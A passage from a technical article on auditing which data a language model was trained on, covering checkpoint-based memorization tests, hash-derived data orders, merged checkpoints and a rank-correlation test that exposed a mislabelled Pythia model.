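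Such a search covers only the data that the trainer discloses, so it misses any copies of the declared texts in a hidden dataset. It can also miss paraphrases and translations because it looks for shared wording.

### When the data mix changes

Training in stages changes the mix of data partway through a run. In OLMo 2, the first stage accounts for at least 90% of the computation, according to Ai2's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and the second contains more scientific text. When such a stage begins, the loss on scientific papers falls, including on papers the model never sees.

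In an invented example, the loss between two checkpoints falls by 0.040 per token on unseen papers and by 0.005 on unseen web pages. Training on a text lowers its loss by a further 0.015. The declared segment is half papers and half web pages, but the verifier's validation set comes from the previous stage and is only 10% papers. The loss falls by 0.0085 on that set, but by 0.0225 on unseen texts mixed in the same proportions as the segment.

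| Declared texts | Raw drop | Effect estimated with the old validation set | Effect estimated with a matched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.0375 | 0.0290 | 0.0150 |
| Never used | 0.0225 | 0.0140 | 0 |

With the old validation set, a completely false list appears to have an effect of 0.0140, almost exactly what the verifier would expect from a true one.

Real shifts can be just as misleading. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the inserted text made up only 0.135% of the tokens in the stage, far less than a planned change of mix replaces, and about 90% of it came from arXiv. This was enough to cause the gain of 0.0421 per token in unused arXiv papers. Unused Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107, and unused posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gained 0.0066. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the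 papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

The remedy is to make the comparison within each source and then combine the results:

effect = Σ πₛ × (drop on declared texts from source s − drop on unseen texts from source s)

where πₛ is the share of the segment that comes from source s. The verifier should also avoid segments that span two stages, since the declared texts from before and after the switch follow different trends. Developers normally save a checkpoint at the end of each stage, so it is usually possible to split the segment there.

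This works only if each source has comparable texts that were not used in training. If the trainer used every article from an encyclopedia or every problem in an exercise set, none are left, and newer articles may differ in subject or style. A trainer who expects an audit could set aside a random sample from each source before training.

### The cooldown

The last stage of pretraining is often a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls to zero while the model trains on selected data. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* followed OLMo 2 13B through pretraining, cooldown and the averaging of its final checkpoints. It measured how likely the model found a sequence and whether it continued the sequence correctly when given the opening. Memorization increased with the number of copies of a sequence. But data from the cooldown became significantly easier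 to extract than earlier data, even though the model had seen the earlier data more often.

This suggests that a verifier could tell a large group of cooldown texts from a large group of early texts. However, the cooldown also uses different kinds of text, and some kinds are easier to recite than others, which weakens the comparison.

Dating a text within the cooldown is harder. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents throughout the 23,852 steps of this stage in the 1-billion-parameter model and measured the effect at every checkpoint:

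| When the model saw the document | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The two groups are nearly indistinguishable in the final model. This is the trade-off behind the re-evaluation curve, measured here on documents that the researchers assigned at random.

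The final effect did rise slightly with the insertion date over the first 90% of the stage, by 0.00036 per 1,000 steps. A verifier could in principle use this slope to date a group, but an error of 0.001 in the group's average effect would move the estimated date by about 2,800 steps. Reducing the error to that level would take around 950 matched pairs, even with the original run as a nearly perfect counterfactual. Documents from the end of the stage would remain ambiguous because the trace weakens again there.

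Checkpoints saved during the cooldown remove most of this difficulty. A document's measured effect was within 0.0011 of zero at the last checkpoint before its insertion and jumped at the next one.

Later training stages further complicate the evidence from a final model. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through Ai2's full post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The average effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after training on example answers, then rose to 0.0199 after training on preferences between answers, although neither model had seen the inserted documents again. On a forgetting curve, that rise would look like a new exposure. After all the post-training, the collection as a whole kept 89% of its original effect, but the pattern across individual documents survived much less well, with only a weak correlation (0.32) between a document's effect before and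 after.

### Merged checkpoints

Developers also average the weights of several checkpoints, because the result often performs better than any one of them. The averaged weights never existed during training, so they have no step number, and different data contribute to them in different proportions.

Suppose a developer merges K consecutive checkpoints θ₁ to θ_K with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. Each checkpoint contains all the updates of the ones before it; *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) calls such updates "temporally nested". If Δₖ is the total change in the model's weights between checkpoint k − 1 and checkpoint k, the average is

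θ_avg = θ₁ + (w₂ + … + w_K) Δ₂ + (w₃ + … + w_K) Δ₃ + … + w_K Δ_K

*QAM* (2026), a paper on merging methods, starts from this exact correspondence between weights on checkpoints and weights on updates. With six equally weighted checkpoints, updates up to the first checkpoint get full weight, those in the next segment get five-sixths, and those in the newest segment get one-sixth. To a first approximation, the merged model therefore shows only a sixth of the loss drop that the newest segment produced in the last checkpoint. A verifier who treated the merged model as that checkpoint could conclude that the trainer never used the newest data.

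A merge blurs dates more when it spans more of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SK Telecom's A.X K2 as an average of six checkpoints taken 25 steps apart, with more weight on the recent ones. This 125-step window blurs dates much less than the usual gap of 1,000 steps between public checkpoints. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the final base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was a merge over 500 billion tokens, which is 2% of its training data but more than the entire Pythia run.

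To make OLMo 2 13B, Ai2 ran the second stage of training four times from the same checkpoint, three times on 100 billion tokens and once on 300 billion, then averaged the resulting weights. A text that occurs in every run has at least four positions in the training order, and each contributes a quarter of its usual change to the weights. If the text occurs only in the longest run, the merged model keeps only a quarter of the change it made in that run.

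In the 13B study, training text was often easier to extract from the merged models than from any of the models averaged to make them. Yet the merged models' loss suggested less overfitting, as one would expect from averaging. A verifier relying on loss would therefore judge the data older or less used than they were, while one relying on extraction would judge them newer or more often repeated.

Averaging model weights reduces recitation in some other settings. *Cheap Forgetting* fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on text containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers. The fine-tuned model recited 97% of the numbers, but an equal average of its weights and the original model's recited none. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that merging models fine-tuned for different tasks makes them forget difficult examples memorized late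 in fine-tuning.

The difference may be that only one of the merged models in those cases had seen the text, whereas the OLMo runs used largely the same data. Averaging could then cancel the random differences between the runs and keep what they had all learned, so that the correct next token ranks first more often even if its probability is less extreme. This conjecture would need to be tested with texts that occur in some of the runs but not in others.

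A verifier can avoid most of these problems if the trainer commits to the separate checkpoints as well as the merged model. The verifier can easily recompute the average to check, up to rounding, whether the released model came from those checkpoints, and then test each checkpoint against its own data order. With the merged model alone, a test on a large group of texts can still give evidence that the texts were used somewhere in the final stage, but it cannot assign them a single place in the order.

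## Testing which data was trained between two checkpoints

If a trainer provides the separate checkpoints, a verifier can test each one against the data that the trainer says came just before it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turns this idea into a complete procedure. It calls any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The paper's own protocol is a set of statistical tests rather than a mathematical proof. The tests take little enough compute to run on every segment of training between two checkpoints, and they help the verifier choose which segments to examine more closely.

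### The procedure

The trainer hands over a transcript, which consists of the training data, the checkpoints, and everything else someone would need to repeat the run, such as the code, the optimizer settings and the random seeds. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Hash the dataset, use the hash to work out the initial weights, the data order and the validation set, and check that the initial weights match the first checkpoint.
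3. For each segment, pick a random sample of the declared texts, e.g. 1%, and compute the loss on them at the checkpoints just before and just after the segment.
4. Compute the loss on validation texts at both checkpoints, and on random texts from the whole training set.
5. Test whether the declared texts fit the segment better than random training texts do, and estimate how many of them the trainer could have skipped.
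6. Check that the validation loss changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
7. Retrain any segments that look suspicious, along with a few random ones, and compare the results with the trainer's checkpoints.

Steps 3 to 5 use each text's memorization score (the mean validation loss minus the loss on the text) and its delta, the change in that score between the two checkpoints. The tests use both the average and the spread of the deltas across texts, because the spread can show that a trainer skipped part of a segment even when the average looks normal.

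### The grid of segments and checkpoints

Choi and colleagues display the average scores in a grid, with a row for each segment and a column for each checkpoint. With invented values, an honest run looks like this:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Segment 2 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Segment 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
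| Segment 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |

Each row stays near zero until the model trains on that row's segment, peaks at the next checkpoint and then declines, so the peaks lie on the diagonal. The part of each row to the right of its peak is a forgetting curve.

For their main experiment, the researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one epoch. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run. Each segment's average score was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that segment, and the jump was even clearer in the deltas. The pattern disappeared when they grouped the texts by a random order instead of the true one, so it depends on when the model trained on the texts, not on some segments being easier than others.

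They also trained GPT-2 for two epochs, reshuffling the data for the second. The peaks appeared in both epochs, even though the model had seen all the texts by the start of the second.

For Pythia, they used the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They tested blocks of 19 consecutive checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of training, with samples of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of each segment. A 0.1% sample of a regular segment is 1,024 sequences. The diagonal became clearer as the models got larger, and in the 1-billion-parameter model it was clear in both the middle and end of training, even with the 0.1% sample.

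The 70-million-parameter model gave a much weaker signal near the end of training. The deltas of the declared texts overlapped almost completely with those of the validation texts, and with small samples, fewer segments peaked at the right checkpoint. Choi and colleagues link the decline to the shrinking learning rate. But the last block of checkpoints, from step 125,000 to step 143,000, also falls entirely in Pythia's second pass over the data, when the model may learn less from each text. The larger model still showed a clear diagonal during its second pass, so repetition alone cannot explain the weak signal.

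### Testing the declared order

A grid is easy to read when the diagonal is strong, but a verifier needs a rule for deciding when a weak one is good enough. The order test compares the declared texts with random texts from the whole training run. The verifier finds the median delta of the random texts and counts how many declared texts lie above it. If the declared texts had no special connection to the segment, each would have a 50% chance of doing so. The probability of getting at least t out of n would then be

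p = [C(n, t) + C(n, t + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n.

Suppose 120 of 200 declared texts lie above the median. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200/4), or about 7. The result is almost three standard deviations higher (p ≈ 0.003), so the verifier can reject the hypothesis that the declared texts are a random selection from the training data.

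When the signal is weak, the sample size matters a lot. If only 52% of the declared texts exceed the median, typical results would be

| Declared texts sampled | Number above the median | p |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 104 | 0.3 |
| 1,024 (0.1% of a Pythia segment) | 532 | 0.1 |
| 10,240 (1% of a Pythia segment) | 5,325 | 0.00003 |

A verifier who finds no significant result with 0.1% of the data should therefore follow the procedure and test more texts before suspecting the trainer.

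The formula treats the median as exactly known, although the verifier only estimates it from a sample. This sample is as large as the one from the declared segment, so it adds about as much random error. With 200 texts in each sample, the p-value for the example is closer to 0.02 than to 0.003. The verifier could fix this by estimating the median from many more random texts or by using a standard two-sample test.

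Choi and colleagues point out that a verifier who combines the counts from all segments needs only a few texts from each. This works well for checking the order as a whole. But if 142 of Pythia's 143 segments are correct, the combined result will be highly significant even though one segment is completely false. A verifier who cares about a specific segment has to test it separately.

A segment can also pass when much of its data is missing. Suppose that 70% of the texts in a complete segment would exceed the median. If the trainer skipped half of the texts, the skipped ones would exceed the median only about 50% of the time, and the share for the whole list would fall to 60%, the same as the 120 out of 200 in the example.

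### Putting a limit on skipped data

To detect skipping, the verifier looks at the texts with the lowest deltas. Texts the model trained on should rarely be among them, because training raises their deltas, but skipped texts should appear there about as often as validation texts.

The verifier first chooses a threshold, such as the delta that 10% of validation texts fall below. Let κ be the share of declared texts that the trainer skipped, and let f be the share of trained texts that fall below the threshold. The share of all declared texts below the threshold is then

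share below = κ × 10% + (1 − κ) × f

The last term cannot be negative, so κ is at most the share of declared texts below the threshold divided by 10%. If that share is 2%, the trainer skipped at most 20% of the declared texts.

The true number could be much lower. If 1% of trained texts normally fall below the threshold, the same observation implies that the trainer skipped about 11%. If 2% do, the trainer may have skipped nothing. A high value is therefore a reason to retrain the segment, but it is not evidence of how much data is missing.

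The limit also has a sampling error. In a sample of 200 texts, 2% is only four texts, and the true share could plausibly be 5%, which would raise the limit to 50%. With 10,240 texts, the limit would most likely be between 17% and 23%, ignoring the error in the threshold.

To test the method, Choi and colleagues simulated GPT-2 runs in which the trainer skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data. They sampled 1% of the data with each of 20 random seeds. The estimates of how much data was skipped consistently separated complete segments from those with missing data, even when only 5% was missing. Estimates for complete segments were also low in Pythia 410M and 1B. In Pythia 70M they were too high to be useful, because many trained texts had deltas as low as those of unseen texts.

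The conference version of the paper, also from 2023, gives a fuller derivation. Choi and colleagues assume that the trainer skipped a random subset of the segment and that the threshold would have been the same if the trainer had used the whole segment. Even if the second assumption fails, the last term remains positive. But they warn that if the skipped texts don't fall below the threshold exactly 10% of the time, the estimate can be lower than the share actually skipped, and this happened in some of their simulations.

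A dishonest trainer could exploit this by choosing which texts to skip. Suppose it leaves out 20% of the texts, all of which have near copies among the texts it keeps. Training on the copies raises the deltas of the missing texts, so perhaps only 5% of them fall below the threshold. If 0.5% of the trained texts also fall below it, the overall share is 1.4% and the supposed upper limit on missing texts is 14%, although the trainer left out 20%. Searching the declared data for near copies before sampling would reduce this risk.

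### Joined runs and invented checkpoints

The same grid can show that a series of checkpoints did not come from one continuous run. A trainer might join the beginning of one run to the end of another, so that the final model could have trained on undisclosed data before the join.

If the trainer in the invented grid switched to another run after checkpoint 2, the scores for segments 1 and 2 would drop to zero at checkpoint 3 instead of fading gradually, because the second model never trained on those segments in that order. Choi and colleagues simulated such a switch after the ninth checkpoint of a GPT-2 run. Memorization of the earlier segments ended abruptly there, and the weights of the checkpoints on either side of the switch were much farther apart than those of other neighbouring checkpoints.

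They used all of the data for this grid. A small sample would make the cutoff harder to see because the traces of older segments are weaker than the peaks on the diagonal. The method also needs a model whose memorization lasts long enough. In Pythia 70M, where Lesci and colleagues found no lasting effect, an honest run could show much the same cutoff, so the verifier would have to rely on the jump in the weights.

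A trainer can hide that jump by inventing checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones:

θ_invented = (1 − a) × θ_start + a × θ_end

where a rises from 0 to 1. The researchers tried this from the fifth GPT-2 checkpoint to the last, and from the 67th to the 80th checkpoint of Pythia 1B. By choosing the values of a carefully, they could make the validation loss look like that of an honest run. But even with 1% of the data, the diagonal was missing for the invented checkpoints. Each of them contains a part of the whole change between the real checkpoints, so the model appears to learn all the segments in between at once instead of one after another.

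The trainer could try to restore the diagonal by briefly training each invented checkpoint on its declared segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that this might move the weights by a suspicious amount, but they don't report testing it.

### Why the data order comes from a hash

A trainer who can choose the data order freely might be able to construct a false training history that passes the tests. Earlier research showed two ways to do this. An attacker who knows the weights at one checkpoint can alter texts, or rearrange real ones, so that training on them moves the weights toward a chosen target. An attacker can also choose initial weights that are already close to the final model's and present them as random.

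Choi and colleagues block both by deriving the order and the initial weights from the dataset itself. The trainer hashes every text, joins the hashes end to end, adds a number r, and hashes the result:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the texts, and ∘ joins two strings. The trainer can choose r, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn the seed s into the initial weights and the data order. The trainer leaves the texts at the end of this order out of training and uses them as the validation set.

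Deriving the data order from the list of training texts prevents a trainer from tailoring a text to the weights at a certain step, because any change to the text changes the seed and therefore the whole run. It also stops the trainer from removing a pirated book from the list after training, because the new list would produce a completely different order. In a run with 18 segments, only about one text in 18 would still be assigned to the segment in which the model trained on it, and the diagonal would disappear. But a trainer could derive the order from a list without the book and mix the book into training anyway, since the tests cover only declared texts.

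The rule also gives the verifier a validation set from the same shuffled collection as the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why this is hard to arrange afterwards. The deduplicated Pile has no validation set with the same mix of text, and filtering out validation texts that overlap with the training data creates a new difference between the two. On some collections filtered this way, a classifier that only counted words and never used the model ranked a training text above an unseen one up to 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which a trainer could do before computing the hash.

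The hash rule requires the trainer to fix the data before starting, although the trainer can compute a new seed for each stage of a run if the stages use large datasets. The rule does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the model does during training. Its protection against specially chosen initial weights rests on an informal argument. Renumbering a network's hidden units does not change how it behaves, so each trained model has an enormous number of equivalent versions. If these versions are far apart, a random start is very unlikely to lead to the one the attacker wants, but Choi and colleagues do not prove that they are far apart.

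The Pythia models predate this proposal. The experiments on them therefore test the memorization pattern but not the hash rule.

### Checkpoint spacing

The tests can show which segment a text was trained in, but not where in that segment. If a trainer used the right texts for a segment but in a different order, the grid would look the same. Choi and colleagues therefore require at least two checkpoints per epoch. With only one, every text would belong to the same segment, and the verifier could not check the order at all.

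Wider spacing also weakens the signal, because texts from the start of a segment have more time to fade before the next checkpoint. According to the logarithmic curve that Chang and colleagues fitted to OLMo 7B, texts spread evenly through a segment keep on average about 46% of their peak effect at the next checkpoint when the spacing is 1,000 steps, and about 28% when it is 5,000. That curve describes repeated, invented facts, so the percentages for ordinary text may differ. But making a segment five times as long removes far less than four-fifths of the signal, because most of the fading happens early.

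The measurements on Pythia 1B are consistent with this. The estimated limit on skipped data rose as Choi and colleagues increased the spacing between checkpoints, but at 5,000 steps it was only about 0.05 for a complete segment, with thresholds at either 10% or 20% of the validation texts. A verifier could therefore rule out that the trainer skipped much more than 5% of the segment, assuming the skipped texts were selected at random.

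A 5% limit still allows a lot of data to be missing. A segment of 5,000 Pythia steps has 5.12 million sequences, so 256,000 of them, or about 524 million tokens, could be missing without exceeding the limit. Closer checkpoints reduce this number by lowering the limit and making the segment smaller.

Many public models have much wider gaps between checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, lists the spacing in several families. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, has checkpoints 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. If the OLMo curve applied there, the texts in a segment would keep only about 7% of their peak effect on average, and those from the first 15,000 steps would keep none of it. A verifier might still detect the segment with a large enough sample, but would mostly be testing its last part.

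A trainer who expects an audit can save checkpoints more often, though this takes more storage. Choi and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could improve the resolution later by asking the trainer to repeat one segment and save more checkpoints, then running the same tests on the shorter segments. The repeated run would have to end close to the original checkpoint for the new checkpoints to be evidence about the original run.

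### The cost of checking every segment

With a 1% sample, the memorization tests cost about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier computes losses for the declared texts at two checkpoints, for the validation texts at one more (the earlier value is already available from the previous segment), and for the random training texts at one. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so the total is

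4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%

This count includes the random training texts at only one checkpoint, but the order test requires their losses at two checkpoints to compute their deltas. Evaluating them at the second checkpoint brings the total to about 1.7%, excluding hashing the dataset and retraining suspicious segments.

A full grid takes much more compute because the verifier has to test every segment at every checkpoint. With 1% of the data, it would take about 6% of the training compute for the 18 GPT-2 checkpoints and 48% for Pythia's 143. The verifier can reduce this by testing each segment only at nearby checkpoints, as the researchers did for Pythia. It can also sample a smaller percentage of the data in large runs, since precision depends on the number of texts, not their share of the segment. At 0.1%, the two-checkpoint tests take less than 0.2% of the training compute.

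### Whole segments and single documents

The experiments show that a declared segment, taken as a group, has a recognizable effect on the next checkpoint in models with up to 1 billion parameters. These models were small even in 2023, but the test should become easier with size, since Lesci and colleagues found a stronger immediate effect in larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters. However, those larger models were also trained in a single stage, with a learning rate that never reached zero.

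The Pythia 1B result also gives a rough idea of how well the test would work for a single sequence. With the threshold at 10%, a limit of 0.05 means that 10% of validation texts but only 0.5% of trained sequences fall below the same delta. If the deltas of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, training shifts a sequence's delta by about 1.3 standard deviations. A trained sequence would then have a higher delta than an unseen one about 82% of the time. Relative to the noise, this shift is considerably larger than in the invented example used earlier to calculate sample sizes, where the effect was less than a third of the noise.

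The test is still too weak to decide individual cases. Under the same assumptions, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen sequences would catch only about 15% of those in the segment. The calculation also depends on the tails of the distributions, where a normal curve may fit badly. It applies to a sequence of 2,048 tokens with a checkpoint on either side of its training date. A verifier who wants to know whether the trainer used one short document would usually have less evidence.

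Without the earlier checkpoint and a narrow range of dates, a single text gives almost no evidence of whether the model trained on it. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at step 97,000 and compared texts from before that step with texts the models would see only later. The data are shuffled, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them, and classifiers without access to the model could not tell them apart. Comparing losses ranked a training text above an unseen one only 50.6% to 51.3% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. None of five more elaborate tests did significantly better than guessing.

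The training texts in that experiment came from the whole run up to step 97,000, so they were on average about 48,500 steps old. Recent texts are slightly easier to recognize as training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested deduplicated Pythia models on texts from different points in the first epoch. Results were worse for older texts, up to an age where they levelled off, and the decline was somewhat faster in the smaller models. The advantage of recent texts was small compared with what comparing two neighbouring checkpoints can provide.

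Later studies have also tried the memorization test in settings it was not designed for. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, applied a version of it to fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with segments of only 10 steps. Their simulated attacker trained on all the declared data but added a small push toward chosen wrong answers. The attack succeeded in 86% of cases, the same rate as with no verification. Choi and colleagues had already listed small, targeted weight changes among the things their tests could not detect, so this result reflects a limit on what the test covers, not a failure to recognize declared data.

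The tests also need a declared list of training data to check. Without such a list, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a base model and a fine-tuned version of it to select texts from a large collection that approximate the training set. A good approximation could reveal what kind of data the trainer used. But many different texts can have similar effects on a model, so selecting a text is not evidence that the trainer used it.

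## Reading the training order from one model

If a trainer has kept only the final model, a verifier has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. But if the model retains recent texts slightly better than old ones, it should, on average, assign slightly higher probabilities to texts used later in training. The verifier can look for this trend across the whole training order that the trainer declared.

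Kuditipudi and colleagues used this idea to design a test to let a developer prove that another company's product runs on the developer's open model, even after the company has modified the model. The developer knows the order of its own training data, and an unrelated model should show no trace of that order. A verifier can use the same calculation to check whether a model fits the order its trainer declares.

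### The correlation test

The tester takes a random sample of the declared training texts and computes each text's log-likelihood under the model, which is the loss with the sign reversed. The tester then ranks the texts by log-likelihood and again by their position in training, and compares the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of texts and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of text i. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

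Random shuffling makes it possible to calculate how often an unrelated model would pass by luck. Suppose a trainer shuffles four texts. There are 24 possible orders, all equally likely, and an unrelated model's ranking of the texts does not depend on which one came up. The chance of a perfect match is therefore exactly 1 in 24. For a larger sample, the tester can shuffle the positions m times and recompute the correlation each time. If k of these random orders do at least as well as the declared one, the p-value is

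p = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

An unrelated model gets a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues skip the reshuffling and use the known distribution of Spearman's correlation, which lets them calculate extremely small p-values.

This guarantee holds for any set of texts, even if they vary in difficulty or include near copies, because the shuffle makes early and late texts comparable. For the same reason, the tester doesn't need a validation set. This avoids the problem of finding matched unseen texts, which is a major difficulty for tests based on memorization scores.

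The guarantee requires the training data to be randomly shuffled. If a trainer put all the scientific papers at the end of training, an unrelated model that predicts scientific papers well would seem to match the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the order within each stage when a model is trained in stages.

The trainer must also fix the order before anyone can measure the final model's losses. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could compute the loss on every text and declare an order that puts the texts with the lowest loss last, which would fit the model far better than the true order. Deriving the order from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, prevents this. Their scheme still lets the trainer choose a 32-bit number, which gives about 4.3 billion possible orders. A trainer who knew which texts the verifier would sample could search these orders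 for one that had a p-value of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by chance. The verifier should therefore choose the sample after receiving the order.

### What a reference model adds

Most of the variation in log-likelihood reflects how predictable the texts are, not when the model trained on them. To remove some of this variation, Kuditipudi and colleagues subtract each text's log-likelihood under a reference model from its log-likelihood under the model being tested, then rank the texts by the difference.

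If log-likelihoods have the same variance under both models and a correlation of c across texts, subtracting one model's values from the other's multiplies the variance by 2(1 − c). With c = 0.95, a tenth of the variance remains, so the test needs about a tenth as many texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues report a reduction of about this size.

The reference model should resemble the tested model but must have trained in an unrelated order. The original and deduplicated versions of each Pythia model are well suited to this. The researchers compared several references for the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model, using 20 million tokens of its training data:

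| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Pythia 6.9B, original Pile | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia 1B, original Pile | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pythia 160M, original Pile | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |

Subtracting the average log-likelihood of 11 other Pythia models gave a p-value of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Several of those models had trained on the data in the same order as the tested one, so the subtraction probably removed part of the signal along with the noise.

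### How many texts the test needs

For correlations as small as those in the Pythia and OLMo models (mostly 0.001 to 0.1), ρ√n approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the model is unrelated to the order. To reach a given p-value, the tester therefore needs about

n ≈ (z/ρ)²

texts, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For p = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, z is 5.61. A correlation of 0.01 then requires (5.61/0.01)², or about 315,000 texts.

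With that many texts, the result would still miss the target about half the time, because the measured correlation varies from sample to sample. An 80% chance of reaching it takes about a third more:

| Correlation | Texts for a typical p-value of 10⁻⁸ | Texts for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,150 | 4,200 |
| 0.01 | 315,000 | 417,000 |
| 0.001 | 31.5 million | 41.7 million |

These numbers are manageable because the texts can be short. The researchers mostly used sequences of 64 tokens. Computing a 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss on a million of them took about 75 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor. For OLMo 7B, the total number of tokens mattered more than how they were divided into sequences, and tokens from the beginning of a training example gave the strongest signal.

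The signal is stronger in larger models. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the Pythia models on 100,000 sequences each. After subtracting the reference, the p-values imply correlations of about 0.03 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

A developer doesn't have to disclose all of its training data for this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using a part it is willing to share, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. The tester doesn't need the weights if an online service reports token probabilities, and even a service that returns only text is enough. The researchers gave OLMo 7B the openings of 3 million training sequences and checked whether a randomly sampled next token was correct. This crude estimate of the token's probability gave a p-value of 0.00016 with one sample per opening and 6 × 10⁻⁷ with four.

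### After fine-tuning and further training

The trace of the training order often survives later changes to the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all derived from Pythia or OLMo. Other developers had fine-tuned most of them, for example on instructions or human preferences, and some were averages of several models.

Of the 29 Pythia derivatives, 25 had a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ for the full training order or for one of the two passes over the deduplicated data. The four exceptions all came from 1.4-billion-parameter models. One still had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The other three showed no clear match, but fine-tuning had damaged them badly, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

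All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and nine were below 10⁻¹³. The other three ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Two of these three came from the revised version 1.7. The order of its second epoch was not available, so the researchers relied on the weaker trace of the first epoch.

The tables also include more than 100 comparisons between a model and an order it did not train on. The smallest p-value among them is 0.014, about what one would expect by chance. Comparing the models' outputs directly is less reliable. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind, the two separately trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models seemed more alike than one of them and its fine-tuned version.

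Further pretraining weakens the trace of training order but can leave it detectable for a long time. The final OLMo 7B had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first epoch, yet testing for the order of that epoch still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 million tokens of test data. For OLMo 1.7, which had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens.

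In the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still clear at step 140,000, where a correlation test on 40,000 sequences gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Lesci and colleagues found no significant effect for many old segments, but they estimated each segment's effect separately from 100 sequences, while the correlation test measures one broad trend across all the examples.

The researchers also trained a 3-million-parameter model on ten passes over a set of children's stories, reshuffling the data each time. They could generally still detect the data order of each of the last four or five passes in the final model, so a verifier can test several declared passes separately. One fine-tuned version of Pythia 6.9B matched the order of the first pass (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²⁹) but not the second (p = 0.58). Its developers may have started from a checkpoint saved before much of the second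 pass was complete.

Data order can affect the text a model writes. Ai2 trained three OLMo 2 7B models on reshuffled second-stage data. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated 640 tokens with one of these models and compared the probabilities that all three assigned to the text. The median p-value for identifying the right model was 0.0014, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. To use this method on a disputed training order, a verifier would have to retrain part of the model on reshuffled data.

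### The mislabelled Pythia model

This test also produced the evidence that the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B was trained on the original Pile. The model's web page, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), instead lists the deduplicated Pile as its training data, which matches Biderman and colleagues' description of the suite.

Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the model with both training orders:

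| Model labelled as deduplicated | p-value, original Pile order | p-value, deduplicated Pile order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 2.8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| 2.8B, first release | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |

The current 2.8-billion-parameter model shows no trace of its documented training order but a very clear trace of the other order. Weak memorization cannot explain the failure to match the documented order, since the smaller 1.4-billion-parameter model easily matches its own. The first release of the 2.8-billion-parameter model matches the deduplicated order, so the error probably dates from when EleutherAI retrained the suite or uploaded the new models.

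The p-value does not show how the error happened. Someone could have trained the model on the wrong file or attached the wrong label to a correctly trained model.

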